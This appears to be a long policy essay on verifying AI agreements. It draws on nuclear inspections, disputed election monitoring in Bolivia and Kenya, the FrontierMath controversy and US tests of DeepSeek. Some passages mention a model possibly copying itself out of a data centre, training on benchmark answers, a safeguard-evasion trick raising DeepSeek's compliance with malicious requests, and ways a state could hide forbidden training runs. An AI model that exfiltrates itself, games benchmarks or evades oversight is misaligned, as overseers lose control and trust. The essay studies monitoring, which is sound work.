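Even skilled inspectors can check only the places they know about. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited. The IAEA's reports on the declared material gave other countries false reassurance about Iraq as a whole.

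A secret AI project could be difficult to spot. Including cooling, 10,000 modern AI chips use roughly 14 megawatts, about as much electricity as 12,000 American homes. An intelligence agency would have to distinguish the building that houses them from thousands of factories and ordinary data centres. A project with a million chips would need about 100 times as much power and be much harder to hide.

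Counting chips as they leave the factory would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China, that would combine limits on computing with tracking of the chips. But if a country acquired two million AI chips a year, records that were 99% complete would still miss 20,000 of them, enough for a substantial secret project.

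Better algorithms make the missing chips more dangerous over time. Suppose training a forbidden model today takes 100,000 chips for three months, and better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds every year. After three years it would take about 3,700 chips, which is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to cover. The countries could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect many more data centres and more harmless work. Gaming chips could also become a problem, since Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

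Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous research, which could slow improvements in algorithms. This restriction would be harder to verify than a limit on training, because a few researchers can test a new idea on a small number of chips. States would probably have to rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence to detect violations.

An agreement could still be useful even if it only delayed a state that cheated. A secret project limited to 10,000 hidden chips would move much more slowly than rivals that openly have a million. Whether that delay is enough depends on how much danger a small project can create, which is harder to predict when algorithms are improving rapidly.

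### How many inspections are enough?

Negotiators may also disagree about how much checking to allow. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests, but their instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By 1963 Washington had reduced its demand from 20 on-site inspections a year to seven. Moscow, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, offered two or three. The two countries then signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification, and went on testing underground for decades. War on the Rocks presents this outcome as a warning for AI.

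The difference between three inspections and seven mattered. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and a cheating state hides ten nuclear tests among them. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one of the tests, and seven would have a 53% chance. If the state hid only one test, the chances would fall to 3% and 7%, so neither side's number would have offered much protection against a single test.

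Better instruments could have narrowed the disagreement. If analysts had been able to use them to identify all but 20 of the tremors as earthquakes, three inspections would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten tests, a better chance than seven inspections offered before. Negotiators of AI agreements could use the same approach. If power meters and chip records account for most of what a country's data centres do, inspectors will need to visit fewer suspicious sites, and the host country will have less reason to resent the inspections.

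Both sides have to trust the instruments, and joint research can help. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This let each side compare its methods on explosions that both observed. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which the two countries had signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

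Researchers from the United States, China and Europe have begun to discuss something similar for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. For example, "Keep AI under human control" is too vague to inspect, so a country could instead claim that "No model above this size went into use before these tests", which records could prove false.

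The paper considers three complementary approaches to verification. Oversight-based verification roughly means inspectors and auditors, proof-based verification means cryptographic proofs, and infrastructure-based verification means devices in data centres, though these matches are also approximate. Each can cover some of the others' gaps. A proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, a device can show that the calculation ran on a particular group of chips, and an inspector can ask why a neighbouring group of chips has no device.

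Shih and colleagues also discuss how the United States and China could do research on verification that both would trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and discussions with governments and industry. Both countries would find it easier to trust a network tap if their engineers designed it together, as Britain and Norway did with their information barrier.

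The two countries could run a first joint experiment without revealing any secrets. They could build a small data centre, fill it with models that anyone can download, and take turns hiding a forbidden training run while the other side looked for it. Together they would measure a detection rate, which neither has today. The rate would probably overstate their ability to catch real cheating, because each side would have a reason to save its best method for later.

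## Disputed verdicts and how monitors answered them

Two rivals could run a joint experiment to measure how often their instruments detect cheating, but the side that a monitor first accuses will probably still dispute the finding. Election observers have long dealt with such disputes. In Bolivia in 2019 they raised an alarm based partly on faulty statistics, and in Kenya in 2017 they praised an election that the country's highest court then annulled.

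### Bolivia's late-counted votes

Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, ran for a fourth term on 20 October 2019. In a 2016 referendum, voters had refused to lift the term limits, but the constitutional court let him run anyway. He led the polls, but it was unclear whether he could avoid a runoff. To do so, he needed either more than half the vote, or at least 40% and a lead of more than ten points.

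*Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) reports that Morales led Carlos Mesa by 7.87 points when officials announced results on election night, with about 84% of the preliminary count done. They then published no new results for almost 24 hours. When they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points, and in the final count it was 10.57.

The Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that observes many elections in the Americas, had sent 92 observers and experts. On 21 October its mission said it was worried and surprised by a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend", according to the text published by MercoPress (2019). The head of the mission told reporters that the earlier figures had clearly pointed to a runoff and matched the mission's own statistics (Reuters, *'Inexplicable'*).

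The mission was right to report that officials had stopped publishing results at the most sensitive moment. But its statement also treated the change in Morales's lead as suspicious in itself, without explaining how the lead would have changed in an honest count. CEPR (2019), a Washington think tank that often criticises the OAS, made this objection the next day and asked for a retraction.

The OAS did not retract the statement. On 23 October its mission recommended a runoff, and a day later the European Union cited the mission's findings in its *Statement by the Spokesperson on the electoral process in Bolivia* (EEAS, 2019). Bolivia's government invited the OAS to audit the election and agreed in advance to be bound by the result.

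On 10 November, after 12 days in the country, the auditors published preliminary findings, and the OAS called for a new election. Morales agreed to hold one. Hours later the head of the armed forces suggested that he resign. Morales resigned and left for Mexico. By 20 November the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had counted 25 deaths and more than 700 injuries in the protests, according to the EU Election Expert Mission's *Bolivia 2019 Final Report*.

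The OAS was only one cause of the crisis. In a poll before the election, 68% of Bolivians said they feared fraud, and the EU's experts thought the authorities' unexplained halt had "irrevocably damaged trust". But Mesa's party and other opponents of Morales cited the OAS when they demanded a new election or his resignation.

### What the reanalysis found

Idrobo and colleagues argued that Morales's share should have risen during an honest count. Bolivia chooses each voting table's ballot counters by lot from the voters registered there. Counting tends to take slightly longer where voters have less schooling, and these voters also favour Morales. Small delays matter because nearly all tables report within a few hours. At the busiest time, a table that took ten minutes longer moved from the 36th percentile of reporting times to the 46th.

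The overnight halt turned this gradual rise into a jump. Photographs of each table's tally sheet went to a central office, where staff checked them before adding them to the count. The checking stopped at 8:07 p.m., but the photographs kept arriving. When the staff resumed the next day, they took sheets from the backlog in an effectively random order.

Suppose there are 100 tally sheets, and a candidate's vote share rises by half a point per sheet, from 10% on the first to 59.5% on the last. Staff check the first 50 in order, and the 50th shows 34.5%. If they then check the other 50 in random order, the next sheet will show 47.25% on average, a jump of almost 13 points without any fraud. In the Bayesian model of belief, a pattern about as likely in an honest count as in a fraudulent one should hardly change anyone's mind.

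The OAS made three main statistical claims in its two audit reports. The table is based on the reanalysis in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024).

| What the OAS reported | Was the pattern real? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in Morales's share after the overnight halt (preliminary report, 10 November) | Yes | Staff checked the backlog in random order |
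| A jump after staff had checked 95% of the preliminary count (final report, 4 December) | No | The method used to draw the trend line created it |
| A sharp rise in the last 5% of the separate official count (final report) | No | The analysis sorted the times alphabetically |

The false jump at 95% came from drawing the trend as a series of local averages. Suppose a candidate's share rises by one point for every 1% of the count, and each average covers the nearest 4%. The average just before the cutoff can use only earlier votes, so it is 2 points too low, while the one just after can use only later votes and is 2 points too high. A smooth rise then looks like a jump of 4 points. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared. The OAS had also left out the 4.4% of tally sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although it reported including them.

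The sorting error was simpler:

```
alphabetical order:   7:01 a.m.   7:01 p.m.   7:02 a.m.   7:02 p.m.
order in time:        7:01 a.m.   7:02 a.m.   7:01 p.m.   7:02 p.m.
```

Nobody outside the OAS could see this error for more than eight months. *Report Bolivia 2019* lists nine annexes that the OAS published with its final report, but none is the statistical data or code. In June 2020 the New York Times reported the first version of the reanalysis in *A Bitter Election. Accusations of Fraud. And Now Second Thoughts* (Kurmanaev and Trigo, 2020). Irfan Nooruddin, the political scientist who had done the OAS's statistics, told the newspaper that the new study was wrong but did not share his data with the researchers behind it. He released the data in August, and David Rosnick of CEPR soon noticed the sorting error, according to CEPR's *Major Coding Error Reveals Another Fatal Flaw in OAS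 Analysis*.

Nooruddin (2020), in *Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election and OAS Statistical Analysis*, restated his finding that the trend had changed late in the count. He also stressed that Morales had an insurmountable lead over Mesa and that only the ten-point threshold was in dispute.

An earlier OAS report may have contained a similar mistake. After Honduras's 2017 election, the OAS published graphs that seemed to show the opposition's lead collapsing in the same way in all 18 departments. Idrobo and colleagues found that the curves were identical and concluded that someone had probably plotted the national trend 18 times. If the OAS had published its data and code then, it might have learned to check its graphs before the Bolivian election.

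### Scholars who still find fraud

The reanalysis does not prove that the election was clean, and Idrobo and colleagues do not claim it does. Mebane (2019), a political scientist who designs statistical tests for election fraud, estimated that some votes were fraudulent, but too few to decide the result.

In *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, Escobari and Hoover (2020) used the 2016 referendum as a clean comparison and argued that Morales's share had risen faster during the 2019 count than it should have. In a version published in 2024, they put the effect at 2.88 points of his lead, which would have been enough for him to avoid a runoff unfairly. They also found that his lead jumped by about 11 points after tables had sent in 95% of the sheets.

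Idrobo and colleagues replied that the trends need not match, since any widening of the political gap between town and country after 2016 would have made the 2019 trend steeper. The jump at 95% is also weak evidence, because the 2016 results jump at the same point. The jump probably occurred only because the tables that reported last had different voters.

This dispute also involved access to data. Idrobo and colleagues wrote that Escobari and Hoover had declined to provide their code or final dataset, so nobody could reproduce the results exactly. An archive entry by Escobari and Hoover, *Replication Data for*, offers data for replicating all the results.

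### The rest of the audit

The OAS based its case on statistics and on an audit of the computer systems, the tally sheets and the storage of election materials. Its auditors reported that the computer systems were insecure and that someone had altered data. The final report alleged that officials had used a hidden server, according to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019).

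The auditors also looked at the handwriting on 4,692 of the tally sheets most favourable to Morales. They found that 226 of these had been filled in by people who each completed two or more sheets at the same voting centre, and they called this intentional manipulation. CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report* objected that the OAS alleged a forged signature in only one of these cases, and that 78% of the centres had four or fewer tables. At a small rural centre, a helper might have filled in the forms for several tables without changing a vote.

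Morales's lead was so close to the 10-point threshold for avoiding a runoff that even 226 sheets, 0.65% of Bolivia's 34,555, could matter. If those sheets were of average size and showed only votes for Morales, throwing them all out would cut his lead from 10.57 points to 9.98, and there would have been a runoff. If they gave him 90% and Mesa 5%, his lead without them would still be 10.08. But throwing out a whole sheet makes sense only if its votes were false, and the handwriting does not show that.

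The EU's two experts independently found serious problems. Some polling stations had 100% turnout, and officials had not annulled any of the results forms they should have. The experts thought poor training or deliberate manipulation might explain the irregularities. Their findings support the OAS's conclusion that nobody could be confident in such a narrow result, but not its stronger claim of deliberate fraud.

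An OAS official gave a different defence in the New York Times report, arguing that the critics were "doing a statistical exercise on documents that are falsified". But if the documents were too unreliable for statistical analysis, the OAS's own analysis of them was unreliable too.

Bolivian prosecutors later concluded, with help from international experts, that technical errors had caused the overnight halt. Luis Arce, Morales's former economy minister, won the new election in October 2020 with 55.1% of the vote. The OAS's *General Elections 2019 and 2020 Plurinational State of Bolivia Final Report*, presented that November, still quoted the audit's conclusion that there had been "willful actions" to alter the results. In 2022, CEPR's *OAS Continues to Dodge Accountability for Actions in the 2019 Bolivian Election* still complained that the OAS had not answered for its errors.

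### Early approval in Kenya

The observers' first statements on Kenya's election of 8 August 2017 were too reassuring. Two days after the vote, while officials were still collecting results forms, the European Union's mission said it had seen no sign of "centralised or localised manipulation" of the voting. John Kerry, who led the Carter Center's mission, praised the election commission and urged the losers to take any complaints to court. The observers called their findings preliminary, but many Kenyans took them as an endorsement.

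The commission declared on 11 August that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by about 54% to 45%. Odinga went to the Supreme Court, which annulled the election on 1 September by four votes to two. It was the first time judges in an African country had overturned a presidential election (Özkaraca and Pratt, *Blaming the Refs*, 2026).

The court's majority objected mainly to how officials had transmitted and tallied the results. The commission had declared a winner before it had all the forms from polling stations, and it did not give the court full access to its servers. The judges did not find that Odinga had won. A parallel vote tabulation by Kenyan citizen observers had come close to the official result, but it could show only that the totals were plausible, not that officials had followed the law.

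The observers had therefore described the voting fairly well, but they had spoken before anyone could judge the rest of the process. Odinga accused them of sanitising fraud. He boycotted the new election in October, turnout fell to about 39%, and Kenyatta won 98% of the vote. Human rights groups reported that dozens of people died in the unrest after the August vote.

### When a government attacks the observers

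A government that receives a bad report can accuse the observers of bias or cite friendlier ones. Özkaraca and Pratt tested both tactics in early 2026 on about 1,000 Kenyans, who read about an imaginary 2032 presidential election. Some read only that the opposition disputed the result. Others also read that the European Union or the African Union had judged the election unfair. Some of this second group then read a reply in which either the president called the observers biased or the government cited the East African Community, a low-quality monitor that had approved the election.

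The critical report cut the average rating of the election's integrity by 36%, from 5.1 to about 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The drop was about the same whether the report came from the European Union or the African Union, and ratings also fell among supporters of the winning side. On average, neither reply reversed the drop. Attacking the observers made people slightly more willing to protest (p = 0.047) and may have made the observers more credible (p = 0.052). However, both replies seemed to help among the president's strongest supporters and backfire among his opponents.

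The second experiment put 205 current and former American foreign policy officials into a simulated meeting of the National Security Council about the same election. The critical report lowered their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. When the Kenyan government attacked the observers, confidence recovered by about 8 points (p = 0.06). When it instead cited the friendly monitor, the effect was similar (p = 0.09). However, officials who heard the attack were less willing to continue American aid, while those who heard about the friendly monitor were not.

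The evidence that the replies worked on officials is only suggestive, because neither effect was significant at the usual 5% level. Only about 2% of the people invited took part, and those who did risked nothing by being wrong. The result still matters for AI, where officials are a more important audience than voters. A developer that cannot discredit an evaluator might do better to hire a second one that disagrees with the first.

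### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, began with OpenAI's undisclosed support for it. The research group Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

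In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. OpenAI turned out to own the problems and to have access to most of them, along with their solutions. Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied within days that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

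Epoch also promised a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Such a set can expose a model that has memorised answers. A model that can really solve 25% of the problems should solve about 12 of the 50, and has less than a 1% chance of solving five or fewer.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, well below the 25% that most people remembered from OpenAI's December chart. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. The released model differed from the December one, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model compute for longer, and Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark. The December chart also included a lower score, obtained with less computing, that was close to Epoch's.

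Epoch handled the complaint better than the OAS did. It admitted its mistake quickly, described OpenAI's access and tested the disputed model itself. But an apology could not show what OpenAI had done with the problems. A written agreement and a hidden set of problems in place before the first score would have left much less to dispute.

### American tests of DeepSeek

The American government's evaluations of Chinese models pose a harder problem, because the monitor openly competes with the party it tests. In September 2025 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also found that the Chinese models were less capable and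 repeated more of what it called misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

DeepSeek had published its own verdict two weeks earlier, in a paper in Nature. It rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when customers used the model with DeepSeek's separate filter for risky content. In February, when several governments restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry had objected that they were politicising technology and stretching the idea of national security.

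The two verdicts could both be right, because they rest on different comparisons. One was based on a comparison with GPT-4o, which was more than a year old by then, while CAISI compared DeepSeek with newer American models. CAISI also tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, without DeepSeek's filter, so its verdict is more relevant to customers who run a downloaded copy.

A Chinese reader still has reason to discount CAISI's accusations, because CAISI may be hostile. Rechecking the results could reduce this problem, since anyone can download the same models, but outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private tests. CAISI could let an institute in a third country, such as Singapore, run those tests. It could also have published the security results separately from the findings about political narratives, which depend much more on the judge's views.

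### What monitors can arrange beforehand

These disputes suggest that a monitor's first statement should describe what it saw and leave the explanation for later. On 21 October the OAS could have reported that officials had stopped publishing results for a day, that Morales's lead had grown from 7.87 to 10.15 points, and that it did not yet know whether an honest count would have produced the same change. An AI evaluator could announce that a model had triggered an alarm in three of 300 runs and that nobody had read the transcripts yet. Apollo Research did something similar when it declined to draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 from its preliminary tests.

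A statement of this kind is less useful to an audience that must act immediately. If a model might be copying itself out of a data centre, the developer should stop it before anyone has confirmed the alarm. The evaluator can recommend a temporary halt without accusing anyone, and set a date for its conclusion.

Idrobo and colleagues recommend that monitors publish data and code with any statistical claim, because outside researchers will find errors in a contested analysis quickly, while a formal review might miss the deadline. They also want observers to decide in advance when to use statistics, and to use established tests. Some AI evaluators already do part of this. METR has released code and data for its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, Epoch publishes logs from many of its tests, and the UK AI Security Institute gives away the software it uses to run its tests.

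Confidential data, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, make this harder, but an evaluator can often publish the code alone. That might have been enough in Bolivia, since anyone who ran the OAS's code on ten made-up times would probably have noticed that it put them in the wrong order. A clean team named by the developer's rivals could repeat the calculation on the confidential data before the report comes out.

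When a monitor finds an error, it should attach the correction to the original report, with the date, the old and new figures, and any conclusion that changes. Otherwise governments and newspapers will keep quoting the first version. A public correction may embarrass the monitor, but it is easy to believe because it goes against the monitor's own interest. Epoch's reply about FrontierMath is one example. METR also re-estimated its earlier results when it changed its set of test tasks in January 2026.

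AI evaluators have done the least about appeals. Kenya's constitution gave Odinga seven days to file a petition and the Supreme Court 14 days to decide it, and both sides knew this before anyone voted. Bolivia's government instead agreed, during the crisis, to a binding audit by the organisation that had raised the alarm, and there was nobody to hear objections to the audit. Similarly, none of the dated commitments in the White House's December pledge specifies who would settle a dispute between a developer and its auditor.

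An appeal to a separate panel protects innocent developers but lets more violators escape, as does a rule that two AI judges must both flag a case. If the panel rereads the same faulty data, it will repeat many of the monitor's mistakes, so it needs the power to demand new evidence. Kenya's Supreme Court tried to get such evidence when it ordered the electoral commission to open its servers.

The parties also have to decide what happens during an appeal. A developer can resume a training run after a two-week pause, but it cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. An agreement could require the accused developer to delay any irreversible step until the panel rules, and give the panel a short deadline so that a rival cannot use a weak accusation to delay the developer for months.
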